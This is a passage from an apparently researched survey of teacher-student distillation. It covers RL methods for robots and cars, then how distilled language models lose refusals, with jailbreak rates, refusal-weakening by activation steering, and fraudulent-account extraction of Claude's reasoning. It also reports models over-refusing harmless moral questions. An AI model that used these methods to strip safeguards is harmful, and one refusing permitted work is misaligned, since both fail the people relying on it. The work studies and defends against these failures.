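The penalty also measures disagreement rather than harm. If a pedestrian is behind the van on 1 pass in 1,000, the average KL divergence is about 0.008. With $\lambda$ at 0.05, the value used for the drawer, the teacher loses 0.0004 points per pass, so training gives it little incentive to slow down for every van. A larger negative reward for collisions would not help, because the teacher never collides, but it would help in A2D, where the rewards come from the student's own runs.

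### Keeping private information out of the teacher

*RAIL* prevents the teacher from using information that the student can't recover. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The teacher acts, and the simulator records what the teacher and the student would each observe at the same moment.
2. Two networks called encoders learn to convert each pair of observations into nearly identical lists of numbers, while keeping different moments distinguishable.
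3. Reinforcement learning updates the policy, which receives only the encoded version of the teacher's observation. The encoders do not change in this step.

After training, the same policy runs on the encoded version of the student's observation, so no separate imitation step is needed.

In one test task, Corners, the goal is in one of four corners and only the teacher knows which. TunnelVision is the obstacle task described earlier, in which the teacher senses its surroundings in all directions but the student has to turn to sense them. In CollectHealth, the agent gathers five boxes in a room, and the student has only a first-person camera. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five training runs.

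| Method | Corners: teacher | Corners: student | TunnelVision: teacher | TunnelVision: student | CollectHealth: teacher | CollectHealth: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 100 | 38 | 100 | 15 | 100 | 84 |
| Student-informed training | 93 | 37 | 95 | 74 | 93 | 49 |
| RAIL | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 98 |
| Reinforcement learning, no teacher | – | 100 | – | 100 | – | 78 |

A control experiment confirms that missing information caused the failures. When the students received the same observations as their teachers, DAgger and student-informed training both reached 100% in all three tasks.

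The encoders had to stay fixed during the third step. When reinforcement learning also changed them, they began to pass on the teacher's private information. The teacher still succeeded almost every time, but the student's success rate fell to 28% in Corners and 18% in TunnelVision. With the encoders fixed, a separate network predicted the goal corner from the teacher's encoded observation with 25.4% accuracy, which is about chance.

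The success rate does not show the extra steps that RAIL's teacher takes. In Corners, a teacher that knows the goal reaches it in 4 steps. One that does not must try the corners in turn, which takes 4, 12, 20 or 28 steps, an average of 16. Both always finish within the 60-step limit, so both count as complete successes.

In TunnelVision, a run fails if it ends in a collision or reaches the time limit. A 100% success rate therefore means no collisions, but the DAgger student's 15% success rate does not show how many of its failures were collisions.

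The evidence comes only from small simulations, and there is no proof that the encoders remove all the information the student lacks. Reinforcement learning without a teacher matched RAIL in the two simplest tasks, and RAIL did better only when the student had to learn from images.

### Letting reward overrule the teacher

When the teacher can't be changed, the student can learn partly from reward. The SoloParkour robot's student did this, as did an earlier method called ADVISOR. For each training example, Weihs and colleagues combine an imitation loss with a reinforcement-learning loss:

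$$L = w\,L_{\text{imitation}} + (1-w)\,L_{\text{reward}}, \qquad w = e^{-\alpha D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_{\text{aux}})}.$$

The auxiliary policy $\pi_{\text{aux}}$ receives the same inputs as the student and learns only by imitation. The student imitates the teacher where $\pi_{\text{aux}}$ can reproduce the teacher's action ($w$ close to 1) and learns from reward where it cannot ($w$ close to 0).

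In Poisoned Doors, ADVISOR learned to enter the code and earned the full reward of 1, while the best earlier method combining imitation and reinforcement learning earned −0.17. Weihs and colleagues also tested a flawed teacher, which gave random advice near the goal in a grid world with rivers of lava. ADVISOR earned 0.94 out of 1 there, compared with 0.02 for pure imitation. They report rewards and success rates but do not count how often an agent stepped into the lava.

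The weighting works less well when a hazard is rare. If the teacher always takes the same action in a given state, $w$ is the auxiliary policy's probability of that action, raised to the power $\alpha$. Beside the van, the auxiliary policy drives on with probability 0.9 and stops with probability 0.1. With $\alpha = 4$, the weight on imitation is 0.0001 when a pedestrian is there but 0.66 when no one is, so on most passes the student still learns mainly to copy the teacher's full speed. If a pedestrian is there on only 1 pass in 1,000, the weight on the empty passes rises to 0.996. Weihs and colleagues mention an alternative that would use the largest disagreement among all the states that look the same to the student, which would almost switch off imitation beside every van.

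Switching from imitation to reward also wastes the teacher's knowledge. When Li and colleagues tested ADVISOR on simulated robots with noisy sensors and no velocity readings, the method treated the teacher as impossible to imitate almost everywhere and performed no better than reinforcement learning without a teacher.

Their own method, Guided Policy Optimization, keeps the teacher close to the student throughout training. In each round:

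1. The teacher acts and collects experience.
2. Reinforcement learning improves the teacher by a small step.
3. The student imitates the improved teacher.
4. The teacher's policy returns to the student's.

The two-door task with rewards of 2 for the left door and 1 for the right shows why this works. Suppose the teacher and student both start by choosing each door half the time. One small training step might raise the teacher's probability of choosing left to 60% when left is safe, but lower it only to 45% when right is safe, because the right door's reward is smaller. The student learns the average, about 52%, and the teacher restarts from that probability in both states. After many rounds, the student always chooses left, whereas imitating a fully trained teacher would have kept it at 50%.

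Li and colleagues prove that, with ideal updates, the student improves as if it were trained directly by reinforcement learning. The teacher again loses the benefit of its information, and in this task it earns 1 instead of 1.5. The practical versions let the teacher stay slightly ahead of the student, within a set limit.

On the simulated robots, these versions generally earned more reward than A2D, ADVISOR and DAgger. They also did well on most of 15 memory games, but did worse on some of the hardest, where the student's memory could not hold everything it needed. In those games, when the limit was too loose, the teacher moved beyond what the student could imitate, and the student never caught up. All these results measure reward, and safety was not measured separately.

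Learning from reward protects only what the reward includes, as the SoloParkour student trained without constraints showed.

### Learning to look

Imitation can't teach a student to gather information that its teacher already has. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, avoid this problem by giving the privileged information to a critic, a network that judges actions, and not to a teacher that demonstrates them. Their method, asymmetric advantage-weighted regression, trains the student to maximise

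$$\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{A(s,o,a)/\beta}\,\log \pi(a \mid o)\Big].$$

The student imitates recorded actions, including its own, and gives more weight to the better ones. The advantage $A$ is the critic's estimate of how much better an action is than the usual behaviour in that situation. With $\beta = 1$, an action that is one point better has a weight of 2.7, and one that is one point worse has 0.37.

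The critic receives the true state, which helps it estimate whether the robot is likely to succeed, and the student's observations, because turning the camera is useful only if the student has not already found the object. Its estimates assume that the student will act afterwards, so they are higher when looking around helps the student succeed.

In a simulated test, a robot arm had to find and pick up an object using a camera on its wrist. A teacher that knew the object's position went straight to it. The distilled student learned to head for the middle of the workspace. This failed when the object was in a corner outside the camera's view, and the student's success rate levelled off at 80%. The student trained with the privileged critic learned to scan the workspace first and reached 100%.

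Hu and colleagues also trained a real arm to search shelves and cabinets for a toy. During training, the critic received the toy's outline in the camera image. Across four search tasks, the student scored between 73% and 92% on a measure of how well it found the toy and kept it in view, compared with 33% to 80% for the same method without privileged information. A general-purpose robot policy, π0, then took over and picked up the toy in 40% to 50% of trials. The reported measures cover the search, the grasp and the number of steps, but not whether the arm hit a shelf.

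The method can't reinforce an action that never appears in its data. In Tiger Door, the data would have to include at least one button press, from a demonstration or a random attempt, before the critic could favour that action.

### A measure of uncertainty that missed hidden cars

Another method gives the student more guidance when it is uncertain. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (Haklidir, 2026) tested this in a simple motorway simulator. The student learned from reward and from a penalty for departing from the actions expected of a fully informed teacher. Five small networks predicted the student's next observation, and the penalty's weight rose from 0.01 towards 0.5 when their predictions disagreed.

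The simulator hid each nearby car at random, independently at every step. In the hardest setting, it hid each car half the time. Guidance seemed most necessary in this setting, but the weight fell to its minimum within about 3,000 of the 50,000 training steps.

Haklidir calls the cause observability blindness. A hidden car appeared as zeros both in the networks' inputs and in the observations they had to predict. All five networks could predict zeros easily, so they agreed even when a car was hidden. Their agreement showed only that they could predict what was visible.

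In the hardest setting, steadily reducing the weight over time gave an average reward of 116.5, compared with 89.2 for the adaptive method and 105.6 for a constant weight of 0.1. Each figure comes from three training runs. The reward combines speed, lane-keeping and collisions, so it does not show which student was safest. Haklidir reports collision rates for only one student, trained with a constant weight of 0.01. That student's collision rate rose from 17.8% in the easiest setting to 26.7% in the hardest.

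The proposed remedy, which Haklidir did not test, is to train the five networks to predict the true state, including the hidden cars. This may not be enough, because networks trained on squared error all learn a hidden car's average position when nothing in the input shows where it is. With enough data, their predictions would agree again but could still be far from the car's true position. Comparing the predictions with the true state during training would reveal this problem better than comparing them with one another.

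Increasing imitation where the student is uncertain, as Haklidir's method is meant to do, may also be the wrong response. ADVISOR instead reduces imitation where the student can't reproduce the teacher's action. If the uncertainty comes from hidden information, the averaging result supports ADVISOR's rule, because stronger imitation only pulls the student closer to an average that may be unsafe.

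### Adding constraints to the deployed driver

*From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (Hartmann and Naghizadeh, 2026) builds safety limits into the student itself. The teacher is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to drive in a simulator alongside copies of itself. The student keeps most of this network, but a planner called differentiable model predictive control (DiffMPC) replaces the final layer, which chose the controls.

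At every step, the planner uses equations for the car's motion to find the best short trajectory. It carries out only the first action, then plans again. The network supplies targets, such as a speed, and the weight given to each target. "Differentiable" means training can adjust the network by working backwards through the planner's calculations.

The planner has two kinds of safety constraint:

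- The car's body must stay between lines that follow the left and right edges of the road, with a margin of 20 centimetres.
- The car must stay outside an ellipse around each of the nearest road users. The planner assumes that each one will keep its present speed and direction.

For two cars that are each 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, the ellipse keeps their centres at least 6.4 metres apart when one is directly behind the other and at least 2.5 metres apart when they are side by side.

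The planner can break these constraints and take a penalty, because sometimes no available action satisfies them all. Hartmann and Naghizadeh limit the total weight of the other goals so that the penalty is larger than any gain from breaking a constraint. In practice, the planner should then keep to the constraints whenever it can.

The student learned by DAgger. It used the same observations as its teacher and started with the teacher's network for processing them, so the teacher had no additional information. The study therefore tests whether constraints can correct the teacher's mistakes and the student's copying errors, not whether they can make up for missing information.

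Hartmann and Naghizadeh tested the students and their teachers on road maps from CARLA and on two sets of scenes from real recordings, nuPlan and Waymo. The smaller teacher's student did better than its teacher on CARLA and Waymo and about as well on nuPlan. The larger, stronger teacher's student failed less often than its teacher on nuPlan and Waymo and did about as well on CARLA. On the Waymo scenes, which were not used in training, the students left the road 16% to 26% less often than their teachers. Distillation took at most 30% of the larger teacher's training time.

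A student can be safer than its teacher because the planner limits which actions it can copy. If the teacher's action would take the car off the road, the planner outputs a different one, even though this increases the imitation loss.

### Hazards that the constraints cannot include

The DiffMPC student would have no safeguard against hitting the pedestrian behind the van. Its planner builds the ellipses from the road users that the student observes. If the student observes fewer road users than the planner has places for, the planner fills each empty place with a small circle 500 metres ahead, which never affects the plan. A hidden pedestrian therefore adds no constraint, and the planner allows the car to pass at 50 km/h. The planner adds an ellipse when the pedestrian steps out, but by then a collision may be unavoidable.

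A backup controller has a similar limitation. PROOF, the system for four-legged robots mentioned earlier, includes a fallback for unreliable perception. Such a fallback can help if a camera fails or its images become too noisy. But a sharp image of a parked van leaves out the one fact that matters while giving no sign that perception has failed.

A run-time constraint can guard against a hidden hazard if engineers base it on something the car can sense. The car can't detect the pedestrian, but it can detect the van and measure the distance to the point where someone might step out. Suppose that point is 10 metres ahead, the car takes half a second to react, and it brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It can stop in time only if its speed $v$ in metres per second satisfies

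$$0.5\,v + \frac{v^2}{12} \le 10,$$

which gives a limit of about 30 km/h. The student could obey this rule without knowing whether anyone was there, just as a walking robot can obey a torque limit without knowing what the ground ahead is like.

Applied strictly, the rule would stop the car before every parked van, because the speed limit drops to about 19 km/h at 5 metres and keeps falling as the car gets closer. Engineers would have to relax it, for example by leaving more room at the side or by assuming a maximum speed for anyone who steps out. They would then be deciding how much risk the car may take. A teacher never has to make that decision, because its input always includes whether someone is there.

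## Language models distilled from answers without refusals

A student trained only on solved maths problems, working code or medical answers never sees a request in training that it should decline. It may turn out less safe than its teacher because nothing in those examples teaches it to refuse. Unlike the camera-only car that hits the pedestrian behind the van, the student isn't missing any information, since it can read the whole harmful request.

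The distillation loss averages the difference between the student's and teacher's outputs over the training prompts. If all of those prompts are maths problems, a student that refuses every harmful request has the same loss as one that answers them all, as long as both solve the problems equally well. This is also true of on-policy distillation, where the student writes its own solutions, but still only to maths problems.

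The student's response to a harmful request therefore depends on how it responded before distillation and on the side effects of training. A model uses largely the same weights for every prompt, so an update that improves its algebra can also change its response to a request for malware. A chat model that its developer trained to refuse can lose that behavior during distillation, while a raw pretrained model, which has only learned to continue text, rarely refuses to begin with and doesn't learn to refuse from the teacher's answers.

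### The DeepSeek-R1 students

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek also released six smaller students, built on other companies' Qwen and Llama models and trained on about 800,000 examples. The company has not published the examples, so outsiders can't count the refusals among them.

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the largest student, R1-70B, with its teacher and with Llama-3.3-70B, the chat model R1-70B started from. It also includes OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini as a reference. GPT-4o judged the responses. The table gives the percentage of tests with a safe outcome.

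| Test | Llama-3.3-70B (before) | R1-70B (student) | R1 (teacher) | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,694 requests that break regulations or company policies | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 | 70.1 |
| 377 requests for help with cyberattacks | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 | 80.9 |
| 500 attempts to misuse a code-running tool | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 | 95.4 |
| 200 instructions to carry out a phishing conversation | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.0 |
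| 810 jailbreak prompts | 17.9 | 25.4 | 26.1 | 43.4 |
| 251 prompt injections (planted instructions) | 74.9 | 61.0 | 59.8 | 84.5 |

The student did worse than Llama-3.3 in five of the six tests. The difference on cyberattack requests is small enough to be chance, but the drop from 70.4% to 43.2% on the code-running tool is not. Zhou and colleagues conclude that distillation reduced safety in all their tests, but the student did better on the jailbreak prompts.

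R1 is a poor model for a student to learn safety from. It responded safely to 7.4% of the cyberattack requests, compared with 80.9% for o3-mini, so even a perfect copy of R1 would be unsafe by that standard. On jailbreaks and prompt injections, the student, R1-70B, scored within about a point of R1 and much farther from Llama, as we would expect if it had learned R1's behavior.

On requests that break regulations or policies, the student scored 46.0%, below both R1 (51.6%) and the original Llama (52.9%), so inheritance from R1 doesn't explain the whole drop. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning damaged the safety training Llama already had.

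They also noticed a change in how the student refuses. An ordinary chat model usually declines at once, whereas the R1 models normally refuse only if their written reasoning addresses safety and concludes that the request is unacceptable. Even when a model refuses, its reasoning may already contain the harmful content. On jailbreak prompts in this comparison, 28.7% of the student's final answers were safe, but only 15.3% of its reasoning traces were.

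The unsafe answers also became more useful to an attacker, which a count of refusals doesn't measure. In the phishing conversations, an automated grader scored persuasion, rapport and argument from 0 to 5. The average score was 1.61 for Llama-3.3, 1.96 for the student and 2.89 for R1.

### The same students tested in Chinese

*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), a study from the telecoms company China Unicom, evaluated all six students. One task used multiple-choice questions to test whether a model recognised risky content. The other posed risky questions and measured how often the model refused, how often it responded responsibly and how often it gave a harmful answer. The figures are average percentages. Those for R1 are calculated from the averages that Zhang and colleagues give with and without it.

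| Measure | Six chat models | Six students | R1 (teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised risky content | 76.2 | 74.0 | 71.4 |
| Refused a risky question | 60.7 | 59.4 | 67.6 |
| Responded responsibly | 55.6 | 50.7 | 67.2 |
| Gave a harmful answer | 5.6 | 3.1 | 0.7 |

Refusals and harmful answers can both fall because a model can respond harmlessly to a risky question without refusing. The average drop in refusals is only 1.3 points. The published percentages fit a set of 463 questions, so that is about six questions. The loss was clearer on discrimination, where every student recognised risky content less often and refused less often than the chat model from the same family. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, recognition fell from 61.5% to 36.1%.

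R1 refused more often than its students here and gave fewer harmful answers, so a failure to refuse by the teacher does not explain why the students' refusals weakened in Chinese.

The comparison with the chat models is flawed, however, because Zhang and colleagues treat all six as the students' starting points. DeepSeek's description of the release names a chat model as the starting point for only one student, R1-70B. The other five were trained from versions without that chat training. Distillation couldn't remove refusals that these five had never learned, so their scores are weak evidence of what it removed.

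For R1-70B, where the comparison is sound, safety mostly improved. Refusals rose from 52.5% to 55.1% and harmful answers fell from 6.9% to 3.5%, although recognition of risky content also fell, from 87.4% to 82.6%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Llama had seen little Chinese and learned some Chinese from the 800,000 examples. If so, the examples probably included safe handling of sensitive questions, at least in Chinese, and the student became more like a teacher that was better than itself.

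A later paper, *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), also finds both gains and losses when comparing distilled reasoning models with ordinary chat models on several kinds of trustworthiness. In one privacy attack, the distilled models leaked information 49.7% of the time, compared with 96.5% for the chat models. But they declined only 8% of questions about events after their training data ended, although they lacked the information to answer them. They also refused 32% of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.5% for the chat models, so they were not simply more compliant.

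### Harmless training can erode refusals

The R1 assessments can't isolate the effect of harmless data, because nobody outside DeepSeek knows what the data was. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) used a public set of about 15,000 harmless instructions with reference answers. They distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into a 3-billion-parameter one, and did the same with pairs from the Gemma and Qwen families. All the students were chat models that already refused most harmful requests. Half of each student's loss came from the reference answers and half from the teacher's token probabilities.

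Budathoki and colleagues varied the format of the training text. Chat models normally receive conversations with markers that show where the user's and the model's turns begin. The researchers trained some students with these markers and others on the same text without them, then ran the safety tests on every student in the usual chat format. As a control, they also fine-tuned students on the reference answers alone, with no teacher.

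The table gives jailbreak success rates in percent on two sets of harmful prompts, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench.

| Student and test | Before | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat format | No teacher, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 22.5 |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 | 13.3 |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 | 31.9 |
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 28.7 |
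| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 41.7 |

Distillation in the chat format made every student less safe on both tests, although the data contained nothing harmful. The tests measured each model before and after distillation, so they show that the students lost refusals they already had.

The last column, which shows the results without a teacher, is the most useful for identifying the cause. Qwen's losses and Gemma's large loss on SORRY-Bench were slightly larger without a teacher than with one. These students had no teacher to inherit the losses from, so the losses came from forgetting. In the other three rows, the teacher's probabilities increased the loss, most of all for Llama on HarmBench, where the jailbreak success rate rose by 27.6 points with a teacher and 10.3 without. Budathoki and colleagues do not give the teachers' own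 jailbreak success rates alongside these results, so it is hard to tell whether Llama's extra loss came from a weak teacher or from stronger training.

Budathoki and colleagues also looked for the forgetting inside the models. Earlier research had found that a chat model's activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts mainly along one direction, called the refusal direction. They measured the cosine similarity between this direction before and after training, where 1 means no change. It was between 0.53 and 0.75 for students distilled in the chat format, and at least 0.97 for those distilled on plain text. In Gemma, the separation between harmful and harmless prompts along this direction fell by about half with the chat format.

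The measure doesn't capture every loss of safety. After Llama was distilled on plain text, jailbreaks on HarmBench succeeded more than twice as often, even though the model's refusal direction was almost unchanged (0.97) and it separated the two kinds of prompt as well as before.

Budathoki and colleagues suggest that a chat model's refusals depend partly on the conversation markers. Training on thousands of examples in which a helpful answer always follows the markers would weaken that dependence. They recommend training on plain text and deploying in the chat format when safety matters most, though this improves usefulness less. On a measure of overlap with reference answers, Llama's score rose from 19.8 to 24.8 with plain text and to 29.0 with the chat format.

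Their own results suggest caution about this advice. Without chat markers, the students trained on plain text were much less safe than the original models. Gemma's jailbreak success rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 19.9% before distillation to 41.0%, and Qwen's rose from 44.9% to 57.7%. Training on plain text seems to have moved part of the damage to a format that the main test doesn't use, but that anyone running an open model on their own computer can choose.

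A further experiment gave teacher and student different formats. The large losses appeared only when both used the chat format. With a plain-text teacher and a chat-format student, Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench was 18.3%, compared with 51.4% when both used chat. Budathoki and colleagues still read the experiment as evidence that the student's format is the main cause. Alternatively, a student may learn less from a teacher in a different format, and therefore forget less.

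### A medical student less safe than both its parents

In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) trained LLaMA-3 8B, a general-purpose model, on answers to harmless questions from a medical model, Meditron-7B. They then gave 50 harmful medical requests to Meditron-7B, the distilled student and the original LLaMA-3 8B, and an automated classifier labelled each response safe or unsafe.

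The student gave unsafe answers to 86% of the requests, compared with 66% for the teacher and 46% for the original model. On a larger set of 5,000 machine-written requests, the rates were 65%, 49% and 48%, respectively. The student's increase over the original model was smaller on this set, about 18 points instead of 40, but there is little doubt that the rate rose.

Jahan and Sun also report how often each pair of models received the same verdict on the 50 requests, from which one can work out how their failures overlap. The student was unsafe on all 33 requests where the teacher was unsafe, and on 10 more. It was unsafe on 21 requests that the original LLaMA-3 handled safely. The teacher was also unsafe on 13 of these, so the student might have inherited those failures, although these may just have been the hardest requests to handle safely. On the other 8, the teacher and the original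 model were both safe, so neither a flawed teacher nor a weak starting point explains the student's failures.

Forgetting remains a possible explanation, but the student may also have become less safe because medical training made its answers usable. A model without much practice in answering questions can be safe because its answers are useless. The original LLaMA-3 refused just 22% of the requests, so it had few refusals to lose. The student refused 8 fewer requests but gave 20 more unsafe answers, which suggests that better answering mattered at least as much as lost refusals.

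The numbers depend heavily on a classifier that may be unreliable here. By Jahan and Sun's count, the teacher gave a substantive answer to only 14% of the requests, yet the classifier marked 66% of its responses unsafe, so some of the responses marked unsafe must have been refusals or evasions. The evidence that medical skill passed to the student is also weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. On harmless questions, the student's answers were less similar to the teacher's than the original model's were by one measure of meaning (0.42 against 0.50) and only slightly more similar by another (0.35 against 0.32).

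The student responded unsafely to 76% of the requests after training on 5,000 harmless examples, and to 86% after training on 10,000.

### Inherited, forgotten or never taught

Testing the student before and after distillation shows whether it lost something, but not whether forgetting or the teacher caused the loss. To isolate the teacher's effect, researchers have to change the teacher and keep the prompts, starting model and training settings the same. To isolate forgetting, they can train the same student on the same prompts with answers that don't come from a teacher, as Budathoki and colleagues did, or with answers from a teacher that refuses reliably. For a student that was never taught refusals, the test is to add them to the data. China Unicom's team did something close to this when they trained the R1 students further on about 50,000 safety and reasoning examples. The average refusal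 rate rose from 59.4% to 66.9%, higher than that of the chat models.

Zhou and colleagues, like Jahan and Sun, tested a student, its starting model and its teacher, but neither study had a second student with a different teacher. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (June 2026) includes such a student. It studies subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait of its teacher from training data that has no visible connection with the trait. This seems to require that teacher and student come from closely related models, which suggests that small statistical patterns in the text, rather than its meaning, carry the trait.

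The researchers used two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, as teachers. They weakened each teacher's refusals by altering its internal activations, at several strengths, while it answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts. They trained a separate student from the same model family on each set of answers, and a control student on the unaltered teacher's answers to the same prompts. The table gives jailbreak success rates in percent on 100 harmful prompts.

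| Weakening of the teacher | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Mild | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| Moderate | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| Strong | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| Strongest | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

The researchers measure transfer as the student's rise over the control student, divided by the teacher's rise over the unaltered teacher. For Qwen2.5 at the strongest setting, this is (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or 0.61. Llama-2's students barely changed until the teacher answered almost every harmful prompt, and then their rise was a quarter to a third of the teacher's.

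The control students had the same prompts and the same training, and their rates were only one or two points above their teachers'. Forgetting therefore had little effect in this experiment, and nearly all of the increase came from the teacher. The training data contained no harmful requests, so a check for them would have found nothing.

That doesn't contradict the extensive forgetting Budathoki and colleagues measured. Their students trained on about 15 times as many examples, and half of the loss came from human-written answers. A control student here trained on text much like its own, so it had little to learn or overwrite.

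It is less certain that the students inherited weakened refusals specifically, because altering a teacher's activations also changes its harmless answers, perhaps by removing caveats or making the writing worse. At the strongest setting, 19% of Llama-2's responses to the harmful test prompts were garbled. The researchers say a further control is needed, in which teachers are altered just as strongly in a random direction. If students trained on those teachers' answers also became easier to jailbreak, the cause would be broader changes in the text rather than the teacher's weakened refusals.

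This route probably matters less for the R1 students because R1 belongs to a different model family from Qwen and Llama. Those students could still have learned R1's habits from the visible content of reasoning that goes straight to the task.

### Safeguards outside the model

A company that sells access to an AI model may also check who opens an account, run separate classifiers that block dangerous requests or answers, and monitor usage for signs of abuse. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, calls these system-level safeguards and distinguishes them from model-level safeguards, such as a model's learned refusals. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that US companies switched off the system-level safeguards on some of their models so that testers could measure the models' capabilities.

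A student can't learn safeguards that run outside the teacher model, such as classifiers and account checks, from the teacher's answers. If a classifier lets an answer through, the text is the same as it would have been without the classifier. If it blocks the answer, there is no answer to train on, and whoever is collecting data will normally discard the error message. An account check happens before the model receives any text.

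If a model answers 10% of harmful requests and a classifier blocks 95% of those answers, the service answers only 0.5% of harmful requests. A student that copied the model perfectly but ran without the classifier would answer 10%, or 20 times as many.

Account checks can recreate the problem of the hidden pedestrian. A service might explain a software vulnerability to verified security researchers and refuse everyone else. Verification status is privileged information because the student receives only the question. If the training data contains both kinds of response, the student learns to explain or refuse at random, in proportion to how often each occurred. If all the data comes from verified accounts, it learns to explain the vulnerability to anyone.

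This also makes models harder to compare. Zhou and colleagues caution that o3-mini's safety mechanisms are not public, so some of its lead over R1 may have come from parts of the service that no student could copy.

### Unauthorised distillation

Since February 2026, AI companies and US agencies have made the loss of safeguards a central argument against rivals who distil models without permission. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, sets out the general case in its *Issue Brief* (2026). It accepts distillation within a company or under a permissive licence, and calls the covert kind adversarial. It argues that someone who collects a model's best answers can copy its abilities "without necessarily replicating the accompanying safety measures". In the brief's example, a student can become good at coding while learning little or nothing of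 the teacher's safety training, which raises the risk of cyberattacks.

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. Anthropic attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It says the companies mainly targeted Claude's abilities in coding, using software tools and multi-step reasoning. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would supply the chain of thought that companies usually withhold.

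Anthropic argues that such students are "unlikely to retain" its safeguards, and that dangerous abilities could therefore spread with many protections removed entirely. It gives no measurements of the students' safety. The reasoning is plausible, because prompts about coding produce few refusals and the classifiers around Claude aren't part of its answers. But the argument covers only what the student fails to learn from Claude, and leaves out any refusals the student already had or its developer adds later.

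In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) stated more carefully that illicit distillation lets developers copy abilities "without creating proportionally robust safeguards". This claim is about safety work that developers skip but could choose to do. Anthropic also reported early evidence that new defences had cut data collection by around 90 to 99%.

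A month earlier, in September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI had named more companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026): DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said that DeepSeek used distillation in training R1. If that is right, R1 was itself a student, and the models that Zhou and colleagues tested were at least partly second-generation copies.

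### What tests of these models found

Government testers have measured the safeguards of models from three of the named companies. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, reported that when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528, an updated R1, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for US reference models. This is the strongest support for the claim that such students lack safeguards.

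On 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as evading security software, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most of the time, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it didn't refuse any of 10 tasks that involved building a working software exploit step by step with no malicious purpose stated. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did, but less often than the other Chinese models tested. CAISI also tried public attacks meant to hijack the model while it worked as an agent, and none succeeded.

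Testing of Moonshot's Kimi K3 was narrower. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks on a simulated company network. The testers were measuring ability and ran the US models with system-level safeguards off, so the assessment doesn't compare safeguards.

These measurements support a weaker claim than Anthropic's. Several models from the accused companies have worse safeguards than US models, but GLM-5.2's refusals show that the protections are not always lost. Part of the measured difference also comes from comparing a model on its own with models that have a full service around them. In its safeguard tests, CAISI ran the US models as the public gets them, with their classifiers on, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers from the published weights.

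The tests also don't show that distillation caused the weaknesses. The companies made their own decisions about safety training, and a company that did little of it would have produced an unsafe model with or without Claude's answers. To separate the effect of distillation from the effect of those decisions, a developer would have to train two copies of one model on the same prompts, one with Claude's answers and one with answers from another source, and test both without outside filters. Only the accused companies could run that experiment on their own models, and none has published one.

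Even a student that kept every refusal would be easy to misuse once its weights were public. CAISI points out that people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals, and for that reason describes its results as a lower bound on the risk. People can do this to any open-weight model, whether or not it learned from someone else's model.

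## Language models distilled from a teacher's refusals

When a student becomes unsafe because its training data contains no refusals, adding some has had mixed results. In one study, researchers trained three chat models on a safer model's answers to risky prompts, and two became clearly less safe. Later experiments had more success when the teacher corrected the student's own answers.

A model can reach a jailbreak success rate of zero by refusing everything, so the rate means little without a count of the harmless requests it refuses. Du, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, describe the trade-off with a simple model. Let $R$ be the share of harmless requests that a model answers and $S$ the share of harmful ones that it refuses. Making the model more or less inclined to refuse in general changes both, but leaves this sum constant:

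$$\ln\frac{R}{1-R} + \ln\frac{S}{1-S} = K.$$

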